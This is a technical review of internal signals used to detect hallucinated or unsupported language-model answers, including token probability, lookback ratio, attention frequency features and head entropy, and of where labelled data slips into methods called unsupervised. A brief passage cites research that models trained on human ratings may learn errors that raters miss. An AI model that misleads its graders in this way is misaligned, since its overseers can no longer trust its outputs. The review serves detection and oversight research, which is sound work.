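# Unsupervised Correctness Signals from Inside Language Models

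## What is a correctness signal, and when is it unsupervised?

A correctness signal is a number that tends to differ between a language model's right and wrong answers. A model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones, and many researchers have worked on automatically detecting false or unsupported output, which they call hallucination. Some signals use only the words, for instance by checking them against a search engine. Others use quantities that the model computes as it writes. A large language model writes text one piece at a time, picking each piece using probabilities that it computes from everything before it. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can record these probabilities and other internal quantities. An internal signal is unsupervised if building and interpreting it requires no answers already marked right or wrong.

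### What a model computes while it answers

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The capital is actually Canberra. Nothing in the wording indicates the error, so the question is whether anything inside the model does.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, the transformer, in which each layer has two steps. An attention step brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward step then reworks each vector by itself. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open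 model from Meta, each hidden state holds 8,192 numbers.

Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. For each token, a head computes a raw score for that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. When the model is about to write "Sydney", one head might put 0.6 of its weight on "Australia", 0.3 on "capital" and 0.1 on everything else. These attention weights show which tokens the head draws on. LLaMA-2-7B, an older Meta model, has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces about five million weights. Any method that uses attention therefore has to summarize them.

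After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the token it actually produced, the token probability, is the simplest confidence signal. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, therefore list length-normalised versions, which average the logarithms over the L tokens of the answer:

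$$\text{mean log-probability} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_i\right)$$

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36, the mean log-probability is −0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model was certain of every token.

Output entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose. At one position it is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, summed over every token v in the vocabulary, and averaging over positions gives a single value for the answer. If the model splits its probability evenly between "Sydney" and "Canberra", the entropy at that position is 0.69. If it puts 0.98 on "Sydney" and 0.02 on "Canberra", the entropy falls to 0.10. Kang and colleagues also use the word "entropy" for an average over several sampled answers,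 and Ostmeier and colleagues compute an entropy of attention weights, which measures how widely an attention head spreads its attention over the text.

### Right, faithful and sure

Papers use "hallucination" for more than one failing, and a signal that catches one can miss another.

An answer is correct when it agrees with the facts. In experiments, this usually means that it agrees with a stored reference answer, which Ostmeier and colleagues test by exact match or word overlap. An answer is faithful when the text supplied with the question supports it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how test sets define hallucination, distinguishes the two, since a statement can be true without support from its source, or supported but false. For example, if a model is given a travel guide that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, the answer "Sydney" is faithful but incorrect,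 while "Canberra" is correct but unfaithful.

Much of the work on attention concerns a narrower situation, in which the supplied text is accurate but the model departs from it. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) calls this contextual hallucination. In that study, only 49.6% of 1,000 news summaries by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat passed a check against the article. An answer that contradicts an accurate source is also false, which is probably why faithfulness and correctness are so often given the same name.

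An answer is confident when the model gives it high probability or produces it again on repeated attempts. There is reason to expect confident answers to be correct more often. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to produce plausible falsehoods when they are uncertain, since they answer anyway. But models can also be confidently wrong. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a case in which two models were each asked the same question about Dickens three times. LLaDA answered *Bleak House* every time, while Dream gave three different answers. All six answers were wrong. A signal that measures confidence could detect Dream's errors but would be very unlikely to detect LLaDA's.

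A correct answer can also have low probability. When asked to name any Australian city, a good model will spread its probability over dozens of correct replies. Kang and colleagues call this aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when the question itself allows many answers. They distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance, but raw token probability mixes the two.

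### Measuring how well a signal works

A signal might give three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three wrong answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one makes nine pairs. The right answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three wrong answers, and the right answers at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two of them. The right answer therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, a proportion of 0.78.

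A signal's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A signal with an AUROC of 0.30 can still be useful. The wrong answer had the higher score in 70% of the pairs, so reversing the signal gives 0.70, but one has to know when to reverse it. In *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 detection methods, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested a detector based on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. Its AUROC was 0.82 on HaluBench, a mixed collection of question-answering tasks, but 0.27 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Reversing the signal on TruthfulQA gives 0.73. They attribute the low score to confident myths, for which the hidden states vary little.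 In the same comparison, HalluShift, a formula that measures the change in a hidden state between two layers, scored 0.31 on HaluBench. Finding out that the signal pointed the wrong way required marked answers in both cases.

Token probability seems to work better on some datasets than others by this measure. In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) measured perplexity on answers from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and found an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 0.57 on TruthfulQA. For Llama 3.3 70B, Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.54 for mean log-probability on TruthfulQA, barely above chance. Their TruthfulQA test used teacher-forced text, meaning answers that the model read instead of writing, so the two papers' TruthfulQA results do not measure quite the same thing. Both results are low, as one would expect on questions where the popular answer is wrong.

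A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Why do without marked answers

Marking answers is expensive. Du and colleagues point out that annotators must judge many outputs, and keep doing so as models and their outputs change. In medicine, the annotators have to be experts.

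Labels also tie a detector to the data they came from. Belikova and Rykov observe that more supervision often raises accuracy on familiar data but makes a detector harder to transfer to other models, subjects and definitions of error. A hospital that wants to check answers about a new drug, for example, may have no labeled answers about that drug. Kang and colleagues consider methods without training generally more robust to such shifts, but the reversals on TruthfulQA and HaluBench suggest that this robustness can't be assumed.

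The most ambitious reason concerns tasks that people cannot grade. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argue that a model trained on human ratings may learn to make errors that the raters fail to notice, and propose reading the answer from its hidden states instead. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a stand-in for such a task. The reader sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and must pick the man's. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. A model using labels it had generated itself was right 80% of the time, as often as with the true labels. This result supports the premise that a model may have information its graders lack. It does not show that any internal signal is reliable, because the method uses the model's predictions and not its hidden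 states.

There is also a case for using labels. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses supervised probes, small classifiers trained on hidden states from answers marked correct or incorrect, citing the limited accuracy of methods without labelled data. According to a theoretical result in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), detection is typically impossible for a detector that learns only from true statements, but becomes tractable once it also sees statements labelled as false. Label-free work on hidden states therefore assumes, as Burns and colleagues state, that the hidden states already hold enough information for a classifier trained on labels to succeed.

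### Three degrees of label use

A training-free score, such as perplexity, is a fixed formula with no parameters to fit. Another example is the Chain-of-Embedding score from *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It averages an answer's hidden states at each layer, then combines how far that average moves between layers with how sharply it changes direction. The same answer from the same model always gets the same score, regardless of what other answers are in the dataset.

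Other methods fit a detector to answers that nobody has labeled as true or false. Contrast-Consistent Search, by Burns and colleagues, makes two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and looks for a direction in the hidden states along which the two versions get confident, opposite classifications. HaloScope, by Du and colleagues, collects a model's unlabeled answers, finds the directions in which their hidden states vary most, and guesses that the answers far out along those directions are false. It then trains a classifier on these guesses, called pseudo-labels. Both methods count as label-free, as do the training-free scores.

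The features at the far end need no labels to compute, but turning them into a verdict requires a labelled readout, a classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong. The two best-known attention methods, as published, are of this kind. Chuang and colleagues compute a lookback ratio for every attention head, which compares its attention to the source text with its attention to the model's own new words. They then train a logistic regression on passages that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had marked as supported or not. Ostmeier and colleagues train the same kind of classifier on head entropy, the spread of each head's attention, with labels from reference answers. Both methods use the labels to learn which heads matter, how much, and in which direction. Without the readout, they produce only a list of about a thousand numbers for each answer.

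Some methods fall between these degrees. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) combines many unlabelled answers with a small labelled set. Papers also classify methods inconsistently, so a paper's category for a method is a poor guide to the data used to build it. Kang and colleagues sort methods by whether they need training and describe the trained group as relying on labelled data, but they include HaloScope, whose training labels are guesses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list their own detector, DRIFT, among methods that use no labels in one passage and call it a supervised probe elsewhere.

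### Where labels slip in

Computing an AUROC requires answers labeled as correct or incorrect. Using labels for evaluation does not make a method supervised if they don't influence the method itself, but often a few of them do.

Labels most often enter through the choice of layer or head. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.741 from hidden states a fifth of the way up the network and 0.898 from those at 85%, so the choice matters. Du and colleagues used 100 validation question-answer pairs to pick HaloScope's layer, the number of directions to keep, and the cut-off between supposed truths and supposed falsehoods, so the method still depends on a small number of labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) chose the layer where Contrast-Consistent Search did best on a set of school mathematics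 problems. One way to avoid using labels here is to fix the layers in advance, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu did when they applied the same relative depths to all twelve of their models.

Someone must also decide whether a high score means right or wrong. Contrast-Consistent Search finds a direction but doesn't determine which end means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the better accuracy, though they also outline a way to choose without labels. Canavan and colleagues likewise kept whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. Choosing the direction this way inflates the result. On three right and three wrong answers, a purely random score averages an AUROC of 0.71 if the better direction is picked using the labels. With 500 of each, the average drops to about 0.51. In a large test the inflation is therefore slight, and the main problem is that a user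 without labeled answers could not choose this way.

The Chain-of-Embedding formula fixes whether a high or low score indicates a correct answer. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers of one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, into correct and incorrect, saw that the hidden states of correct answers moved further and turned less, and chose the signs of the formula's distance and turning terms to match. This is a light use of labels, since the same signs are then used for every other model. But the four datasets they inspected are among the six on which they later tested the score.

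Anyone who wants to use a score to decide whether to withhold an answer or send it to a person needs a threshold. AUROC doesn't reflect this need, because it covers all thresholds at once. Belikova and Rykov note that uncertainty scores typically require threshold calibration, and the standard tools for turning raw scores into probabilities, such as Platt scaling, learn the conversion from labeled answers. One way to set a threshold without labels is to declare half of the answers right and half wrong. Burns and colleagues did this for the baseline they compared against, which raised its accuracy by about five points, but they had already used labels to balance their datasets. Canavan and colleagues give the contrasting example of a search for malicious code, where nearly all the available samples are likely to be harmless and nobody knows the exact share.

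## Does attention to the source text show whether an answer is faithful?

When a model summarises an article or answers a question from a document, each attention head divides its weight between the source text and the words the model has already written. A natural guess is that the model makes unsupported statements when it draws mostly on its own words. Chuang and colleagues measure this division with the lookback ratio, and Lookback Lens, the detector they trained on labelled examples, detects unsupported statements clearly better than chance. There is much less evidence about how well the ratio works without a trained detector.

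### The lookback ratio

Consider one head at the moment when the model is about to write a new token. The source has N tokens, the model has already written M tokens, and the head gives weight $a_i$ to token i. The ratio compares the average weight on a source token with the average weight on a new one:

$$A_{\text{source}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=N+1}^{N+M} a_i, \qquad \text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{source}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

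Suppose the source has 100 tokens, the model has written 10, and the head puts 0.6 of its weight on the source and 0.4 on the new text. The average source token gets 0.006 and the average new token gets 0.04, so the ratio is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.04), or 0.13. Once the model has written 100 tokens, the same split gives the average new token only 0.004, and the ratio more than quadruples to 0.60. A longer source lowers the ratio. With 200 source tokens and 10 new ones, the same split would give 0.07.

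Averaging per token corrects for answer length when a head spreads its weight evenly over all tokens. Such a head has a ratio of 0.5 at any length, whereas the share of its weight on the 100 source tokens would fall from 0.91 to 0.50 as the answer grew from 10 to 100 tokens. For other kinds of head, the ratio can still drift with length. At the first token of an answer, there is no new text to average over. *LEMON* (2026), a later study that reuses these features, sets the average for new text to zero there, which makes the ratio exactly 1 for every head in every answer.

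*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) points out that Lookback Lens treats the entire prompt as the source, including the question and any standing instructions. A head that attends to the instruction "answer in one sentence" therefore counts as attending to the source.

A model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token. If it is equally likely to write "Sydney" or "Canberra", the weights at that step are the same whichever it picks. They can at best mark a place where errors are likely, because the chosen word affects the weights only from the next step on. Matys and colleagues therefore describe each token by the weights from the step after it, while Chuang and colleagues average over several tokens.

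### The trained detector

Lookback Lens averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text, which gives 1,024 averages for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Its logistic regression multiplies each average by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is supported.

To get labels, Chuang and colleagues had the model write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o marked the unsupported phrases. Human checkers agreed with its verdicts on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers.

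They tested the detector in two ways. In the marked-span test, it receives either a complete unsupported phrase or a stretch of clean text, with the start and end of each span taken from the labels. In the sliding-window test, it receives every run of eight consecutive tokens, and a window counts as unsupported if any part of it overlaps a marked phrase. Only the sliding-window test resembles real use, where nobody knows in advance where an unsupported phrase begins. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on hidden states from layer 28 of 32.

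| Detector | Trained on | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states | Questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states | Summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The AUROC of 0.66 matters most to someone who wants to use a ready-made detector on a new task. Windows are harder partly because many contain both supported and unsupported words. The learned coefficients must also be partly specific to the task, since the detector still reaches 0.85 or more on windows from the task it was trained on. Results on the marked spans may also overstate how well the detector works. Clean spans include everything before the first unsupported phrase, and the ratio changes with position, so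 a classifier could score somewhat better just by recognising where in the answer a span sits.

Classifiers trained on hidden states do about as well as those trained on lookback ratios on marked spans. On windows of text, they do better on the task they were trained on but worse on a new one, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers and reflects what the text is about, so a classifier has more opportunity to learn the topics of its training set.

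The detector also transfers to a larger model, though it performs somewhat worse there. None of the 1,600 heads in LLaMA-2-13B-Chat obviously corresponds to a head in the 7B model, so Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same answers and fitted a linear map from the larger model's ratios to the smaller one's. Fitting the map requires text but no labels. On marked spans from the other task, the transferred detector had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.78, compared with 0.84 for detectors trained directly on the 13B model.

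### Using the detector to choose the text

If the detector recognises unsupported text as the model writes it, it can also help the model avoid such text. In guided decoding, the model samples eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each and adds to the answer the one that Lookback Lens scores highest. This repeats until the answer is complete.

Chuang and colleagues trained the Lookback Lens detector on one set of news summaries, then used it to choose among sampled candidates when summarizing 1,000 articles from another set, XSum. GPT-4o judged 58.6% of the guided summaries to be supported by their articles, up from 49.0% without guidance. Choosing with hidden-state classifiers instead gave between 47.5% and 48.9%, so sampling several candidates did not help by itself. A text-only model that checks whether one passage follows from another reached 59.0%, but it was trained on about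 731,000 labelled examples, compared with 1,000 for Lookback Lens.

The gain on questions was smaller, from 71.2% to 74.2%, and guidance by hidden states gave 73.0% to 73.9%, so little of that improvement can be due to attention in particular. GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and graded the XSum summaries, so the detector might have learned some of its grader's quirks, although the close agreement with human checkers makes a large effect unlikely. The method also can't remove an error that appears in all eight candidates.

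### Other ways to summarise attention

Matys and colleagues kept the logistic regression but changed its inputs. They use attention to the passage only, not to the question or instructions. Their simplest feature is the sum of a head's attention weights on the passage. The others measure how similar the heads in a layer are to each other, how widely a head spreads its weight over the passage, and how much it differs from the average head in its layer. Because the sum tends to fall as the answer gets longer, they also give the classifier the passage's share of the total text length.

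When Lookback Lens was retrained on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with different prompts, a detector trained on summaries and tested on questions had an AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.66. In the same test, the sum feature scored 0.72 and 0.66 on the two question sets. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the sum feature scored 0.67 and 0.71, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for Lookback Lens.

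Some of that advantage comes from selecting heads. Matys and colleagues tried several selection rules and reported the one with the best results on the test sets, which lets test labels influence the method. With all heads included, the sum feature's score on XSum drops from 0.67 to 0.58, below Lookback Lens. The large advantage when training on summaries and testing on questions remains, so attention to the passage itself seems to be a more stable feature than attention to the whole prompt, at least for that transfer. Attention does not always transfer better than hidden states, though. On Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden-state classifier trained on summaries scored 0.86 on one question set and 0.77 on the other, while the best attention feature scored 0.77 and 0.85.

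A sum or an average also throws away the shape of the attention. Take four source tokens with weights of 0.15 each, and compare them with weights of 0.30, 0, 0.30 and 0. Both add up to 0.6, so both give the same lookback ratio, but the second pattern jumps up and down. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, measure this jumpiness. They treat a head's weights along the text as a signal, like a sound wave, and use a Fourier transform to split it into slow and fast variation. They then discard the slow part and take the size of what remains:

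$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}$$

Here $z_j$ is the fast-varying part of the weight at position j. Each head has one value for the source and one for the new text, and a logistic regression trained on labelled tokens combines these values. Qi and colleagues show an example in which a supported and an unsupported token have identical lookback ratios in one head but clearly different values of ρ.

They interpret high values as fragmented, unstable attention, but attention focused on a single token can also produce high values. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring weights, a simple measure of roughness that they use in a proof, is 0 for the flat pattern above, 0.27 for the alternating one, and 0.72 for a head that puts all 0.6 on a single token in the middle. A head that picks out the right word is therefore "rougher" than one whose attention alternates, and the classifier needs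 labels to learn what roughness means for each head.

The gains are modest. Across two collections of labelled answers, RAGTruth and HalluRAG, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.81 on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, from 0.80 to 0.82 on the 13B version, and from 0.848 to 0.853 on Mistral-7B. The largest improvement was on summaries by the 13B model, from 0.67 to 0.74. Performance still drops sharply on a new task. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a detector trained on questions scored 0.67 on descriptions of structured data, compared with 0.63 for lookback ratios and 0.86 for the same features when trained on those descriptions.

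All these methods need attention weights, which fast software usually doesn't store. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, computes attention in small blocks and discards the weights as it goes, and Matys and colleagues list this as a limitation. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) avoids the problem by computing summary statistics during the same pass. It also uses a separate small model to read the source and the answer, so the detector works even when the model that wrote the answer is closed. Adding attention features significantly improved detection in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and reading model, and never significantly lowered it.

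### What remains without the classifier

Chuang and colleagues list the need for 1,000 to 2,000 annotated examples among the limitations of Lookback Lens. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, nevertheless describes the method as unsupervised and needing no labelled data.

The obvious label-free version would average the ratio over all heads and flag low values. There seems to be no published test of it, and Chuang and colleagues give one reason to doubt that it would work well. In their classifier, a high ratio is a sign of supported text for some heads and of unsupported text for others, so a plain average would let these opposite signals cancel. They retrained the detector on question answering with only ten heads at a time and tested it on summaries. The AUROC was 0.65 with the ten most positive coefficients, 0.60 with the ten most negative, and 0.71 with the ten largest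 in magnitude. They conjecture that the positive heads tie the answer to the source while the negative ones keep it consistent with itself.

But the coefficients may exaggerate the conflict. When two heads behave almost identically, a regression can give one a positive coefficient and the other a negative one, even though each would get the same sign if used alone. Matys and colleagues found that heads are strongly correlated. When they compared heads individually, without a classifier, attention to the passage was on average higher for supported than for unsupported text in most of their models and datasets. In some datasets, this held for nearly every head. A plain average of passage attention would probably beat chance on those datasets. It is unclear by how much, because a difference in averages can be statistically significant but too small to sort individual answers.

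Evidence from related problems is mixed. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports that averaging over all heads largely hides the signal, but it measured attention to the preceding token, not to a source. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) finds that the same three heads in Llama-2-7B, and the same four in Mistral-7B, separate supported from unsupported answers across three datasets, but finding these heads requires labelled examples. Qi and colleagues also ran ReDeEP without training it on labels. ReDeEP combines attention to the source with a measure of what the feed-forward layers contribute. Its average AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.63 on the three models, compared with 0.79 to 0.85 for trained lookback ratios.

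The closest label-free method to the lookback ratio is *PAS* (2025), which was designed for models that describe images. For each object the model names, PAS adds up the attention to the words already written and uses the sum directly to judge whether the object is in the picture. The sum was significantly higher for objects that were not. Because PAS uses a total instead of a per-token average like the lookback ratio, it depends in its own way on how much text the model has written.

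In *Attention Satisfies*, an older study, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern in questions with no source text. They treat a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in", the constraint is the player's name. They measured how strongly the last token of the prompt draws on the constraint, added this up over all layers, and sorted the questions by the total. Accuracy rose with the total, which they computed without any fitting.

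Yuksekgonul and colleagues' detector, SAT Probe, does use labels. It takes each head's largest attention weight on the constraint tokens and combines the heads by logistic regression. They tested it on ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts and three sizes of Llama 2, from 7B to 70B. It was about as good as the model's confidence in its answer, often marginally worse, and combining the two usually worked best. Unlike the model's confidence, SAT Probe can estimate separately whether an answer meets each of two constraints, such as a film being by a given director and having won a given award. It can also flag a likely failure halfway through the layers, before the model has produced anything. But someone has to mark which words are the constraints.

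It is less clear what attention to a name measures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a player's popularity from the attention weights alone, with a correlation of at least 0.65 on new players, and the language models were more accurate about popular players. Strong attention to "Kobe Bryant" may therefore largely reflect how much the model learned about him in training. That would make it useful for judging answers from memory, which is a different task from checking an answer against a document.

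### Attending to the source and still getting it wrong

The lookback ratio measures how much attention weight a head places on the source, but not where in the source. If a travel guide mentions both Sydney and Canberra, a head can have the same ratio whether it attends to the right city or the wrong one.

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) compares one attention head of the speech model Voxtral-3B during good and bad transcriptions. When the transcription is right, the head's attention moves along the recording in step with the words, but when the model hallucinates, the attention returns to the start of the recording and stays there. The amount of attention need not drop, because the head is still attending to the recording. To detect this pattern, the paper adds a feature that measures how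 similar a head's attention is from one step to the next.

Waldendorf and colleagues also adapted the lookback ratio, using the total attention weights on the audio and on the written words instead of the averages. If 0.6 of the attention goes to the audio and 0.4 to the written words, the ratio is 0.6, however long the transcript is. On parliamentary speeches, a logistic regression on these ratios detected errors better than output entropy did. Its area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that suits rare errors, was 0.67 on Voxtral-3B, against 0.44 for entropy, and 0.56 against 0.49 on Qwen-2-Audio. Random guessing would score about 0.03 on this data.

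The detectors again transferred poorly. On noisy phone calls, the Qwen-2-Audio detector flagged 67% of transcripts when only 21% contained invented text, and plain perplexity ranked the transcripts better. Detectors trained on transcription and applied to speech translation scored 0.15 and 0.08, close to the 0.05 expected from guessing, while detectors trained on translation reached 0.44. Only about a fifth of the 50 heads whose ratios mattered most for one task were also in the top 50 for the other.

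Even attention to the right word does not guarantee that the model uses it. An attention head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, computed from the attended token's hidden state, and adds the result to its output. If that vector is very short, even a weight of 0.6 contributes almost nothing. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) studies attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of the attention. When a sink is in the prompt, its weight counts as attention to the prompt, whether or not the sink contributes anything to the head's output. Binkowski et al. show mathematically that earlier attention-based detectors depend implicitly on these sinks, and their own classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors.

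Later layers can also discard information that attention has brought in. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images and found high attention to the image even when the answer was wrong. The layer with the most attention to the image gave the right answer only 7.7% of the time. The layer where that attention varied most smoothly across the image recovered the right answer in 43% of cases, but deeper layers then overrode it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in text. Models sometimes misreport a value in their context, even one they have just computed, and many of these errors arise at the final stage, when the model turns the value into an answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found some attention to the constraint in questions that the model got wrong. A low lookback ratio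 may be a reason to check an answer against its source, but an answer with a high ratio can still be wrong.

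## Does widely spread attention predict a wrong answer?

The head entropy of Ostmeier and colleagues measures how widely a head spreads its attention and, unlike the lookback ratio, does not depend on which tokens receive it. A classifier trained on head entropy and marked answers predicts correctness well and keeps much of its accuracy on new question sets. Wide spread alone is a much less reliable sign of error, because it goes with wrong answers in some heads and right answers in others.

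### How to measure spread

A head's weights at one token form an attention row. For a row with weights $p_1, \ldots, p_T$, the 2-Rényi entropy is

$$H_2(p) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^2$$

For the row of attention weights (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the squares add up to 0.9412, and the entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that sum, is 0.06. For the row (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the squares add up to 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible value for four tokens. The highest value for T tokens is log T, so entropy can increase as a text gets longer. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens a head draws on, which is 1.06 for the first row and 4 for the second.

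Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens receive which weights. A head that puts 0.97 of its weight on "Australia" has the same entropy as one that puts 0.97 on a comma, if their remaining weights match. The user therefore doesn't have to mark which tokens belong to the source, but entropy can't be used to distinguish a relevant word from an irrelevant one.

The more familiar Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is 0.17 for the first row and 1.39 for the second. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the two measures on random rows and found that they closely rise and fall together, so either should work in practice.

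To describe an answer, the method computes the entropy of every attention row and averages it for each head, over either the question's tokens or the answer's. A logistic regression then combines these averages, and this is the only step that needs labels. Its penalty on large coefficients sets many of them to exactly zero, so the classifier uses only some of the heads.

### Would more training change the pattern?

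Ostmeier and colleagues explain the link between spread and correctness through training. A head turns its raw scores into weights with a function called softmax, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the model's errors. How strongly a change in the scores affects the weights depends on the softmax Jacobian, a table that lists how much each weight changes when each score changes slightly:

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

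Its diagonal entries are $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the others are $-p_i p_j$. In the first row above, the largest entry is only 0.03, so small changes to the scores barely affect the weights. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) describes how the training signal to the scores can vanish when one weight is close to 1, because almost every entry is then close to zero. According to Ostmeier and colleagues, widely spread patterns are therefore the ones that further training would still change. If a question produces many such patterns, training has not yet fixed how the model handles it, and the model is more likely to get it wrong.

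The argument depends on how one condenses the Jacobian into a single number. In an appendix to the February 2026 version of their paper, Ostmeier and colleagues state that its Schatten-2 norm is exactly the 2-Rényi entropy. This is incorrect. The Schatten-2 norm, also called the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a uniform row over K tokens it equals $\sqrt{K-1}/K$, which falls once there are more than two tokens, while the entropy keeps rising. A later version uses the trace instead, the sum of the diagonal entries:

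$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2(p)}$$

The trace always rises with the entropy, so the corrected statement holds. The trace is also a valid norm for this matrix, because the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. But other norms rank the rows differently. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) uses a norm that gives, to a first approximation, the largest total change in the weights when no score moves by more than one unit.

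| Attention row | 2-Rényi entropy | Trace | Frobenius norm | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Uniform over 4 tokens | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Uniform over 100 tokens | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

All three norms show that the peaked row is hard to change, but they differ on whether an even spread over 100 tokens is easier to change than an even split between two. With 100 tokens, the weights can shift in 99 independent ways, but in each they move by only 1% of the change in the scores. The trace is high because it adds up all 99 effects.

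Another, larger gap in the argument is that the Jacobian is only one factor in a training update. The update also depends on whether different weights would reduce the model's error. A head may spread its attention because averaging over the whole sentence works best, in which case its entropy is high but changing its weights would not reduce the error. Ostmeier and colleagues see an advantage in computing the Jacobian without a reference answer, but for the same reason it can't show whether a change would reduce the error.

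They looked for evidence in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, by tracking each head's entropy through training. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each head contributed to the final correctness classifier. The heads with the highest entropy contributed most. This fits the theory but doesn't test its main claim. Testing that would require measuring how much each head's pattern changed with further training. A simpler explanation is that when a head's entropy is always near zero, it can't differ much between right and wrong answers, so it is little use to a classifier.

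### How well the trained classifier works

Ostmeier and colleagues tested head entropy on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7B to 32B. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MedMCQA. HotpotQA supplies passages and requires combining facts from several of them, and MedMCQA consists of multiple-choice medical questions. They trained each classifier on 50,000 examples, though accuracy levelled off at about 10,000. They prompted the models for very short answers, such as one to three words on TriviaQA.

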